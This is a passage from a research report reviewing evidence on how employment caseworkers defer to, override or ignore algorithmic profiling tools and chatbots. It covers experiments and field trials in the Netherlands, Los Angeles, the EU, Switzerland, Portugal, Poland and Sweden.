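The top row is the most worrying because most caseworkers could answer the easy questions without help, but a wrong suggestion led many of them to get these wrong. They also rejected good advice, getting 35 per cent of the hard questions wrong even when the chatbot was always right. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with a bad chatbot about as often as with a good one. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better. This is closer to deference, as this report defines it, than anything in the Dutch studies, because how often caseworkers agreed depended more on the caseworker than on the quality of the advice.

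The most likely reason the results differ is that the contrary evidence was easier to use in some experiments than in others. The Dutch participants saw it in plain words beside the score and had only one decision to make. The Los Angeles caseworkers could check the chatbot only against their memory, because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. The students in the simulator had the evidence on the screen but were busy with the joystick. If this explanation is right, a caseworker is fairly safe from automation bias when Marta tells her about the missing software skills, but much less safe when the file contains an error that nobody mentions.

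The kind of task may also matter. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something, which is harder than checking a fact. Profiling scores are predictions, but so was the Dutch teacher score, which few people followed.

### Advice that fits a belief

Officials could also follow advice mainly when it matches what they already think of the person. To test this, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second and third studies varied the surname shown beside the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw "El Amrani", a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background.

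Among 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the low score when the teacher was named El Amrani and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch name, an odds ratio of 1.50. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as selective adherence, but the evidence is thin. The result is significant only on a test for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), while the usual two-sided test gives p = 0.083. Among participants who had read the task properly, the gap was smaller and not significant.

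The algorithm did not widen the gap between the two names either. The gap was one percentage point when the score came from an algorithm and almost seven when it came from consultants, although chance could also account for that difference. The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who were less likely to follow the score against El Amrani than against the other name (5.0 per cent compared with 8.3 per cent). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. They also accept that civil servants answering a panel with links to the government may have wanted to appear unprejudiced.

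Other research supports selective adherence more strongly than this one result does. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which members of the public relied more on a risk score when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. They also cite Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky court records, where judges tended to accept low scores for white defendants and override similar scores for black defendants. Selective adherence can also come from beliefs that are not prejudices. Friso Selten and colleagues reported in 2023 that street-level officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. This could make a recommendation useless as a second opinion, since it would influence only caseworkers who already agreed with it.

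The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest test of whether human overseers prevent discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Germany and Italy add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. In 2023 they asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from each of twelve pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

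One group of professionals chose without advice. Another had a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality, and a third had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups how their systems worked, including that relying on the generic one could lead to discrimination.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

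This slight influence still changed who benefited. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Because its small effects on individual choices all push in the same direction, a biased tool can do harm even in an office where people often disagree with it, and a high override rate would not reveal that harm.

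Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their overseers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. The first conclusion fits the low rate of agreement. The second needs qualifying, because the professionals' stated preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices just as much when they had no advice. The experiment still supports the Commission's own reading, in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), that individual oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination.

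### Attempts to make people question advice

The best-known remedy for overreliance on automated advice is to make people decide before they see it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with other ways of making people think first. According to the summary in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), deciding first reduced overreliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that let them skip this step.

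An employment service could impose the step anyway, but caseworkers who resent it might type whatever gets them to the next screen. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time and become a formality, or can make people hold more firmly to a mistaken first view. These are reasons for caution rather than measured effects.

Once a service knew how long people had stayed unemployed, it could also use the caseworkers' first judgements to count how often they changed a correct answer to follow wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, describes this count as a measure of automation bias.

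Warnings have a poor record. Skitka's students were warned that their computer made mistakes, and the professionals in the Commission's study were warned that the generic system could discriminate. Neither experiment had a comparison group without the warning, so the warnings may have done some good. Gosciak and colleagues report that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings work, and that a warning can also reduce trust in correct suggestions. In their own experiment, a correct suggestion tripled accuracy on the hard questions, a gain that would be lost if a warning discouraged caseworkers from using the chatbot.

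In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some participants about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. Those participants followed fewer wrong instructions but still missed events that the computer had failed to announce. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. A caseworker with such training might examine a recommendation to refuse Marta coaching more closely but still not think to ask about her wrist.

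Explanations and practice have also helped less than hoped. Walter (2023) cites an online laboratory experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect advice. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of use. Under the European Union's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems are expected to remain aware of automation bias, but this evidence suggests that awareness alone will not prevent it.

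The findings on accountability conflict. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would have to answer for their performance. Telling them this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that an employment service could make caseworkers more careful by telling them they are accountable. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in their Allegheny County study, cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias.

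A service might also require written reasons. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more of the AI's wrong figures when rejecting a figure meant extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that participants with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors. A service could remove the incentive to accept a recommendation by asking for a reason whether or not the caseworker followed it, but caseworkers would then have to write something in every case.

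Caseworkers would need extra time to check the advice, and the chatbot saved them almost none. The Los Angeles caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 seconds without it.

### The queue, the supervisor and the person across the desk

None of these participants had clients waiting to see them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance, but *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the findings on time pressure are inconsistent and may depend on the task. Researchers therefore cannot adjust the error rates from an experiment to fit the workload of a Greek counsellor with 665 clients.

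Experiments also show the advice to every participant, whereas caseworkers in an office can stop using a tool. The Los Angeles chatbot also had a 14-week trial in real work, and the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* notes that use tended to decline. Caseworkers who never open a chatbot avoid its errors but also miss its benefits. A profiling score that appears automatically in every file is harder to avoid.

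Experience with a system could make officials more or less likely to defer to it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose participants made one decision with a system they had never seen before, expect that deference may grow as officials get used to systems that usually work. But a caseworker who has watched a tool fail for years might trust it less than a participant would.

These experiments also leave out supervisors. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their professionals afterwards and found that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. In the experiment, they had no employer who could reward or punish them for overriding it. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, draws on a study of Poland's profiling system to argue that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology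 all shape how frontline staff oversee an algorithm. An experiment with an invented case can imitate the technology much more easily than the other three.

The largest omission for fair procedure is the person affected. In the Dutch experiments, a personnel officer supplied the evidence against the score, and the teacher never spoke. The first study varied how strongly this evidence contradicted the score by giving the lowest-scoring teacher either the best evaluation or a mixed one, which made little difference to how many people followed the score. It did not test the effect of a hearing. Researchers could film an actor as Marta, change only what she says about the software, and see whether caseworkers change their decisions. But these caseworkers would not have to tell Marta the result. Facing her might make a refusal harder to give, or it might make "the system recommends it" more tempting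 to say.

Researchers can get closer to real conditions by giving the advice to a random selection of working staff. Grimon and Mills (2025) did this in *Better Together?* with child protection workers deciding which reports to investigate. Staff in such an experiment have real queues and supervisors, but the researchers can no longer deliberately give wrong advice and count who follows it.

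## Field experiments with caseworkers in Switzerland and Portugal

In 2005, the Swiss government gave about half the caseworkers in 21 employment offices a system that recommended labour market programmes for their clients, and found that caseworkers can leave such advice unopened.

### Recommendations that caseworkers ignored

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes the Swiss trial. For each jobseeker, the system estimated how many months of stable employment she would have over the next year if she started a given type of programme now, or if the caseworker assigned none for now. For one jobseeker, it estimated 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job search course. The screen marked the best options in green and the worst in red. Earlier Swiss research had found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than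 chance, so the government had reason to think the system would help.

The researchers randomly chose which caseworkers could see the recommendations. Of those who had clients during the trial, 142 had access and 132 did not. For comparison, the researchers also computed recommendations for the second group's clients but did not show them to the caseworkers.

Caseworkers picked the system's first choice in 12 per cent of cases, whether or not they had access to the system. Both groups picked one of the options it marked as best in 29 per cent of cases. The override rate was 88 per cent when measured against the system's first choice, yet the system had no detectable influence on what caseworkers chose.

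The computer logs explain part of this. Caseworkers opened the recommendations for only 37 per cent of the jobseekers they could have checked. Twenty-one of the 142 never opened any, and in Geneva hardly anyone did. Caseworkers might still have followed the recommendations they did open, so Behncke and colleagues estimated the effect of opening one:

effect of opening = difference in matching rate between the two groups ÷ share of recommendations opened

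Because the matching rates were almost identical, this was also close to zero. The estimates for the whole sample, excluding Geneva, ranged from zero to a fall of five percentage points, and none was statistically significant.

The system's recommendations often differed from what caseworkers usually did, so agreement between the two does not explain why caseworkers ignored it. In Bern, the system's first choice was to wait in about 10 per cent of cases, whereas caseworkers assigned no programme to about 65 per cent of jobseekers. The system did not account for programme costs, so a caseworker with few places could not have followed it for everyone. A shortage of places does not explain the result either, because access to the system made little difference even among jobseekers who got a programme. Its first choice was among their first three programmes in 27 per cent of cases when caseworkers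 had access and 26 per cent when they did not.

Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers trusted their own experience more than the recommendations, or feared that the government would later make them binding. Canadian staff had resisted a similar system because they thought it threatened their jobs, and Canada abandoned it before any office had used it. Swiss caseworkers also had other aims. About 40 per cent said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the client's personal situation, while about 35 per cent named lasting employment and 25 per cent a quick return to work. An estimate of months in employment is of little use to a caseworker who sends someone on a course to restore his confidence.

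Employment outcomes did not clearly differ between the groups either, but this result can't show whether the recommendations were good, because nobody acted on them. Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers a bonus for following the system during a trial. This would allow a test of the recommendations, but it would also give caseworkers a financial incentive to defer to the system.

### Predictions without recommendations in Fribourg

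The canton of Fribourg later tried a system that was harder to avoid and proposed no action. It predicted how many days each jobseeker would be unemployed. The canton wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more support. Arni and Körtner analyse the cases of 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014 and the 86 caseworkers who dealt with them.

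At the first meeting, the caseworker filled in a questionnaire about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence, salary expectations and applications, and recorded her own forecast in days. The system combined her answers with administrative records, using about 250 variables in all, and showed its prediction in a randomly chosen half of cases. According to *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, the caseworker's own forecast appeared on the same screen. She could therefore see how far she and the system disagreed.

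Caseworkers also resisted this system. They found the questionnaire slow and repetitive, and most refused to complete it until their supervisors made it almost compulsory. By October 2013, about 90 per cent of cases were included.

The system's predictions were poor. They explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3 per cent. When the system predicted 100 more days for one person than for another, the first was unemployed for about 4 days longer on average. The same difference in caseworkers' forecasts corresponded to about 33 days. Both sets of forecasts were too short on average, the caseworkers' by 82 days and the system's by 65.

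This failure made the experiment more informative about deference, since it amounted to giving real caseworkers advice that was close to noise. If they had recognised how poor the predictions were, the predictions should have made almost no difference. The table shows the estimated effect of displaying a prediction, calculated from Arni and Körtner's results:

| Outcome | Prediction of 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | More than 180 days |
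|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's later forecast | 24 days shorter | 6 days shorter | 3 days longer |
| Second meeting within 30 days | +5.9 points | −1.1 points | −1.5 points |
| Left for a job within 3 months | +6.6 points | −0.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Left for a job within 12 months | +5.0 points | +2.7 points | −0.8 points |

The first row is the least certain. Only 1,174 cases had a second forecast, which caseworkers recorded about three months later, when they knew much more about the person. The 18-day gap between the first two columns could be due to chance, though some versions of the analysis that do not use fixed cut-offs find a significant difference. Caseworkers' forecasts were already too optimistic, so shortening them probably made many of them less accurate.

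The results for early meetings and for leaving within three months are stronger. The effect on each was at least seven percentage points larger for people with short predictions than for those in the middle group, and both differences are statistically significant. The difference after twelve months is not statistically significant. Displaying predictions had no clear effect on programme places, sanctions or the number of applications that caseworkers required.

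Caseworkers therefore did the opposite of what the canton wanted. Swiss guidelines recommended one or two meetings a month for people with slight obstacles to finding work, but only one every two months for the most employable. Caseworkers gave the extra early meetings to people shown on the screen as having good prospects. Because the predictions were so poor, these people's prospects were hardly better than anyone else's. Among jobseekers whose predictions stayed hidden, those with short predictions were no more likely to leave within three months than those in the middle group.

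Extra meetings alone are unlikely to explain the faster exits. Showing caseworkers the prediction led to an early second meeting for about six in every hundred people with short predictions, and to an earlier exit for between six and seven. For meetings to explain all of those exits, nearly every extra one would have had to lead to a job. Caseworkers may also have been more encouraging, or pressed harder. People with short predictions lowered the minimum monthly pay they would accept by about 360 francs more when the caseworker saw the prediction, though this estimate is imprecise. Their later earnings were not noticeably lower. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect on exits, and the true figure could be much smaller.

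### Why a favourable prediction might bring more attention

Arni and Körtner reject the obvious explanation, cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy clients to get good results for little work. Caseworkers who wanted easy successes would have held more early meetings with people whom they themselves expected to find work quickly, but caseworkers who saw no prediction did not do this. The pattern appeared only when the system displayed its prediction.

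Arni and Körtner propose instead that caseworkers were avoiding blame. If Marta is still unemployed after a year and her file contains no prediction, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether her caseworker did too little or her case was hard. If the file shows that the system predicted she would find work in 80 days, the caseworker can less convincingly claim that the case was hard. A favourable prediction therefore becomes a benchmark that the caseworker works harder to meet.

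In their model, the system predicts a duration of *p* days, and supervisors expect the case to end within κ*p* days, where κ measures how much leeway they allow. After seeing the prediction, the caseworker expects the person to be unemployed for *b* days without extra help. An effort of *e* reduces this to *b*(1 − *e*). To meet the benchmark, she needs

e ≥ 1 − κp/b

Suppose κ is 1 and the caseworker expects Marta to need 100 days to find a job. If the prediction is 80 days, the caseworker must shorten Marta's unemployment by 20 per cent, and if it is 50 days, by 50 per cent. If the prediction is 120 days, the caseworker doesn't have to shorten it at all and can spend the time on someone else.

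A second version of the model adds luck, so effort makes missing the benchmark less likely but cannot rule it out. Effort reduces this risk most when the caseworker expects to finish close to the benchmark. If the system predicts 80 days and she expects 250, she will probably miss the benchmark whatever she does, so she has little reason to try. The model therefore implies that effort should rise most when both the system and the caseworker expect a short spell.

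The results mostly fit the main pattern. When the system and the caseworker both expected a spell of 90 days or less, displaying the prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. When the system predicted a short spell but the caseworker expected 91 to 180 days, displaying it made no difference. When she expected more than 180 days, the estimated increase was about 6 points, although the model implies that she should give up in this case. The estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise.

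Early meetings fell by 7 points when both the system and the caseworker predicted an unemployment spell of 91 to 180 days. Caseworkers have limited time, so the extra meetings for some people may have left less time for others.

The weakest part of Arni and Körtner's argument is the assumption that supervisors looked at the predictions. There is good evidence that Swiss supervisors cared about results. Employment offices receive a performance score, half of which depends on how many days of benefit they pay, and most supervisors check it at least once a month. In a survey from about the time of the trial, 23 per cent of caseworkers had written targets linked to the score, and 57 per cent discussed their results with a supervisor without formal targets. But none of this shows that a supervisor ever compared a result with the system's prediction. Caseworkers also recorded their own forecast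 in every case, and a short forecast did not lead to more early meetings. If supervisors could see the predictions, they could presumably see those forecasts too, so the argument holds only if the system's prediction counted for more than the caseworker's.

A different form of cream-skimming could also explain the results. A caseworker who is unsure of her own forecast may not know which clients are easy until a second opinion confirms it. She would then concentrate on easy clients only after seeing the prediction, and most when it agreed with her, as the data show. Arni and Körtner did not measure how certain caseworkers were, or which clients they thought would benefit most from a meeting. A later trial could separate the two explanations by showing predictions to all caseworkers but only some of those predictions to supervisors.

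The researchers registered the trial in June 2026, a month after the date on the paper and twelve years after the intervention ended. Registering it this late could not prevent them from picking out the one result among several that happened to be significant. Early meetings were one of four measures of what caseworkers did, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

Even if the explanation is wrong, the experiment shows that a prediction can affect how officials treat people even when it doesn't recommend an action. An employment service that replaced the recommendation "refuse coaching" with the prediction "68 per cent" to give caseworkers more freedom might find that they were still working to satisfy the system, but in a different way.

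### Explanations for Portuguese counsellors

Supporters of profiling often suggest that caseworkers would use scores better if they could see the reasons for them. A trial in Portugal tested this idea between October 2019 and June 2020. The Portuguese employment service sorts people by their risk of being unemployed for at least a year. According to *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), counsellors then assign them to support such as retraining or job search courses.

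The trial used a new algorithm that rated each person's risk as low, medium or high, based on 95 inputs. Counsellors in six job centres had to look at the rating when someone registered. They then kept it or replaced it with their own, and scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. In three centres, 79 counsellors also saw a feature explanation, a list of the six personal details said to have influenced the rating most. The 77 counsellors in the other three centres saw only the rating and the underlying risk score.

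The lists came from a method called SHAP, which calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20 per cent. Adding only a woman's age raises it to 30, adding only her schooling raises it to 25, and adding both raises it to 45. Age contributes 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 15. Schooling gets 10 by the same method, and together they account for the whole increase of 25. With 95 inputs, the method averages over far more combinations.

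Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, point out that a counsellor may read such a list as a description of what keeps people out of work, when it actually describes how the algorithm reached its result. The list can also change for reasons unrelated to the jobseeker. If the model includes years of work experience as well as age, the influence attributed to them may be split between the two, and either could drop out of the top six.

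Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, looked for details on which the counsellors and the algorithm disagreed. Using only the centres without explanations, they estimated which details went with a high rating and which went with counsellors changing a rating. College education stood out because, with other details held constant, the algorithm was more likely to give graduates a high rating, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. Wan and colleagues infer that counsellors believed a degree protects people from long-term unemployment. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the counsellors' behaviour rather than by asking them.

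The study then compared counsellors' final ratings with what had happened by December 2021 in the 5,728 cases that the algorithm had rated high-risk. When the list did not include college education, counsellors who saw explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When it did, the gap was 10.4 points larger, or about 14 points in total.

The extra loss came mainly from cases in which counsellors changed the rating. The table shows how much less accurate changed ratings were than kept ones, calculated from the estimates of Wan and colleagues:

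| | College education not in the top six | College education in the top six |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor saw no explanation | 43 points | 16 points |
| Counsellor saw the explanation | 39 points | 28 points |

Counsellors who replaced a high rating lost accuracy in all four groups. Among those who saw no explanations, the loss was much smaller when college education was one of the algorithm's main reasons. Their doubts about these ratings may have reflected actual labour market conditions, or they may have been good at identifying the graduates who would find work. Showing counsellors that college education was a main reason removed part of this advantage.

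Wan and colleagues think the list drew counsellors' attention to the degree and away from other relevant details. A counsellor who sees "college education" as a reason for high risk may lower the rating because the reason looks absurd, without asking whether this graduate is likely to find work. The reason can look absurd even when the rating is right. This failure differs from automation bias because the counsellor makes a worse decision by departing from the system.

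The accuracy figures need some caution because the ratings can influence the outcome they predict. If a counsellor lowers a graduate's rating, the graduate may get less help and stay unemployed for longer, which makes the counsellor look wrong. If she keeps the high rating and the help works, the algorithm looks wrong. The pandemic, which began partway through the trial, may also have kept people out of work who would normally have found jobs, making high ratings look more accurate than they were. Both problems affected all six centres, so they distort the estimated loss of accuracy from changing a rating more than they distort the comparison between counsellors who saw explanations and those who did not.

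The explanations also changed counsellors' confidence. Among high-risk cases, displaying college education as a reason raised confidence by about 0.17 points on the five-point scale when counsellors kept the rating, and lowered it by about 0.16 when they changed it. Counsellors who went against the displayed reason were less confident and less accurate, so their lower confidence was appropriate.

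In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues identified seven details that seemed to weigh most in counsellors' own judgements, including age and whether a person's last contract had simply ended. They compared cases in which at least four of the six details on the list were among these seven with cases in which none were. Displaying the explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more in the first group. A counsellor who already thinks that older people struggle to find work sees "age" on the list and feels confirmed, although the list gives her no evidence that the rating is right. Two jobseekers with equally reliable ratings could get different treatment because the reasons listed for one match what the counsellor already believes.

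These effects nearly disappear when averaged over all cases. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, found that explanations in the same intervention slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. The large fall in accuracy therefore occurs in one kind of case, which the researchers found by searching the data for a disagreement. To confirm it, researchers would have to specify the disputed detail before running a new trial.

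The 2024 paper does not report how often counsellors kept the algorithm's rating, so its estimates show that changing a high rating tended to make it less accurate, but not how many jobseekers this affected. Even with that figure, the trial could not have measured deference to the rating, because every counsellor saw one. *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020), from the same project, examines the counsellors' own accounts of the tool.

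### What six job centres can establish

The Portuguese researchers wanted to assign explanations to individual counsellors but, for technical reasons, had to assign them to whole job centres. The results are therefore weaker evidence than thousands of cases would normally provide, because people who register at the same centre share its managers, habits and local employers. If the three centres with explanations happened to have less experienced counsellors, that would affect all their cases, and collecting more cases from the same centres would not help.

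Six centres can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. If the explanations had no effect, the actual division would still have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest fall in accuracy of all 20. A test that treats the centres as the units of the experiment can therefore never give a p-value below 0.05, or below 0.10 if it allows for effects in either direction. Yet Wan and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the fall in accuracy. The 2022 paper's tests reshuffle individual cases, as if each jobseeker had been assigned separately, and the 2024 paper mentions no adjustment for centres. The comparison also depends heavily on how one of the three centres without explanations works, because it handled 62 per cent of that group's registrations during the trial.

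Wan and colleagues have a partial answer. Their main results compare different kinds of case within the same centres. A centre that is generally worse at rating people would be worse whether or not college education was on the list, so the comparison would cancel that out. They also note that confidence rose more when the list overlapped more with counsellors' beliefs, which general differences between centres would be unlikely to explain. This makes the extra 10.4 points more credible than the 3.5. Their answer does not cover centres that differ in how they handle graduates in particular. A centre near a university may see young graduates looking for a first job, while another sees graduates in their fifties whose firms have closed, and the same rule of thumb about degrees would work better in one than in the other.

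The Swiss trials had less trouble with this but had other problems. Fribourg's system randomised jobseekers within each caseworker's caseload, so differences between offices or caseworkers could not produce the result. However, a caseworker who sees predictions for half her clients may start to treat the rest differently, which would make the measured effect too small. Behncke and colleagues randomised caseworkers instead for that reason, and they had enough of them for a fair comparison. A trial of explanations that followed their design and assigned 156 counsellors individually would have been far more convincing than one with six centres.

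### Influence without an override

Neither Swiss trial found that the system's output changed whom caseworkers placed on programmes. In 2005 they ignored explicit recommendations about placements, and in Fribourg the predictions changed the timing of meetings but not who got a programme. The trials may understate how much caseworkers defer to such systems, because each lasted less than a year and staff knew that the system was being tested. Still, Swiss caseworkers had to be pushed to use a system at all, which counts against the assumption that caseworkers will readily let a computer decide for them.

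The two Swiss results probably differ partly because one response took more effort than the other. To follow a 2005 recommendation, a caseworker had to find a place on a different programme, often for someone they would not have sent on one, whereas responding to a Fribourg prediction only meant calling someone back sooner. Fribourg's caseworkers also had the prediction in front of them, while those in 2005 had to look up the recommendations. An employment service that wants its system to influence caseworkers would do better to show its output on the main screen than to make it more accurate. This is uncomfortable, because the Fribourg system had influence while predicting almost nothing.

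The Portuguese results cast doubt on the hope that explanations would help counsellors use such influence well. Wan and colleagues argue that counsellors also need to know why the algorithm links a detail to higher risk, and to find out afterwards whether their own assessment or the algorithm's was correct. The Portuguese counsellors received no such feedback. A counsellor who lowered a graduate's rating in November 2019, for example, would not have learned from the trial whether the graduate was still out of work a year later.

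The Fribourg effect is the hardest for jobseekers to challenge. A jobseeker who is refused coaching can ask the caseworker for reasons and dispute them, but one who waits seven weeks for a second meeting, while a person with much the same prospects waits three, has no decision to appeal against. The caseworker has not followed or overridden a recommendation either, and may not know that the number on her screen affected whom she called first.

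## How often caseworkers override deployed systems, and with what effect

Poland and Sweden both used profiling in routine casework for years. Caseworkers departed from it in fewer than one in a hundred cases in Poland in 2014 and in roughly one in seven in Sweden in 2022. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an override.

### Poland's three profiles

When the Polish labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012, more than two million people were out of work and programmes were very scarce. According to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people got a place on one in 2011. The law gave priority to certain groups, but these covered about 90 per cent of the unemployed, so in practice local staff chose who got a place. The ministry could not give those staff orders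 because the employment offices belonged to local government, but in 2014 it changed the law and supplied the offices' software.

The new system gave each person points for 24 items. Eight of them, including age, sex, education and time without work, came from the registration file. The other 16 came from an interview with a caseworker, whom Flaszyńska (2020) describes as the jobseeker's permanent contact. The points measured the person's distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it, which together determined her profile.

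The shares below come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, and the time limits come from the ministry's 2014 regulation, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (Dziennik Ustaw). AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes who was in each group.

| Profile | Typical members | Share | Help available | Longest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Qualified, active people likely to find work soon | 2% | Mainly job placement, with other help in "justified cases" | 180 days |
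| II | People short of skills or education but thought promising | 65% | Placement and counselling, with training, work experience or subsidised jobs as options | 540 days |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | 33% | A few inexpensive measures, which many offices did not offer | 720 days |

The line between profiles II and III mattered most, because people placed in profile III lost access to most programmes. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later concluded that this lack of support helped keep them unemployed.

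A caseworker could reject the computed profile but had to enter a justification in the system. An office could also set a new profile later if the person's circumstances had changed or the plan had ended without leading to a job. The jobseeker could not contest the result itself. Someone wrongly placed in profile III could therefore wait almost two years for another assessment if her caseworker did not change the profile at the start and her circumstances stayed the same.

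### One change in 170

AlgorithmWatch reports that staff changed "just under 1 in 100" profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), give a more exact figure of 0.58 per cent, or about 1 in 170, for the system's first half-year. Their source is a ministry report on the reasons for changing profiles in 2014. In that half-year, 51.7 per cent of staff never changed a profile, and in almost a third of offices nobody did.

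The 0.58 per cent includes both moves from profile III to profile II, which gave people access to programmes, and moves in the other direction, which took that access away. It therefore does not measure how many people gained from an override.

The ministry treated the low figure as good news. The Polish tool measured "employment potential", which nobody can observe, whereas most profiling tools predict an outcome that the service can later check. The ministry's analysts did not test the tool properly. They argued that it worked because staff had not objected en masse. This argument is circular if staff defer to the tool, and the ministry's own documents noted that staff avoided making changes. In November 2014, the ministry tried to encourage more changes by adding a list of ready-made reasons for staff to choose from.

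Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think that changes probably became more common after that. Their evidence on later practice is a 2019 survey of one caseworker in each of 190 offices, which asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong:

| When the profile seemed wrong | Share of caseworkers |
|---|---|
| Always changed it | 18% |
| Mostly changed it | 40% |
| Changed it about half the time | 9% |
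| Mostly left it | 24% |
| Never changed it | 9% |

In the survey, caseworkers reported how often they acted on a disagreement, which is usually unknown when override rates are reported. If "mostly changed it" means three times in four and "mostly left it" means one in four, they acted on about 59 per cent of their disagreements. If they acted on the same share in 2014, the override rate of 0.58 per cent would mean that they disagreed with only about 1 profile in 100.

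That is hard to believe, because the government's own evaluation found that 44 per cent of local offices considered the tool useless in their daily work. Staff probably acted on far fewer disagreements in 2014, when, according to AlgorithmWatch, they lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors. They may also have exaggerated their independence in the survey.

Caseworkers may also have settled some disagreements with the system before it calculated anything. Many of the interview questions sounded open, but the caseworker had to match each answer to a fixed list. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness or a criminal record, and no "other" option. In the 2019 survey, 61 per cent of caseworkers said that in at least half their interviews they met situations the lists did not cover. When caseworkers chose the nearest option, they also chose how many points the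 person got. Niklas reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit what the jobseeker expected, while others treated the computer as the final decision-maker, but nobody has counted how many did either.

Because the profiles predicted nothing that anyone could check, the Polish figures cannot show whether staff were right to change the few they did.

### Sweden's tool and the overrides it discouraged

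Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined that question in Sweden, where the employment service introduced its tool in 2020. The tool used 26 inputs, including people's history with the service, what they reported about themselves, and postcode data such as local unemployment and median income. It predicted each person's chance of finding full-time work within six months and their chance of finding part-time work, then added the two to give a score between 0 and 1.

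The tool was not very accurate. By the service's own account, it classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. It had little information about individuals, so it relied heavily on postcodes. The outcome data used to train it were also unreliable. When the service checked case files by hand, 20 to 25 per cent contained notes of a job or course that was missing from the register.

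The score led to one of three recommendations. In 2022, people with scores below 0.2 got "intensive support", such as training or language courses. Those with higher scores got "independent search", which meant looking for work mostly alone. After 250 days of unemployment (180 days from September), the minimum score for independent search rose steadily. People who scored below this minimum but above 0.2 got "job search assistance", in which a private firm coached them and helped with applications. A person's recommendation could therefore change from independent search to coaching even if her predicted chances stayed the same.

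Caseworkers saw the category but not the score, so they could not tell someone who had barely qualified for independent search from someone almost certain to find a job.

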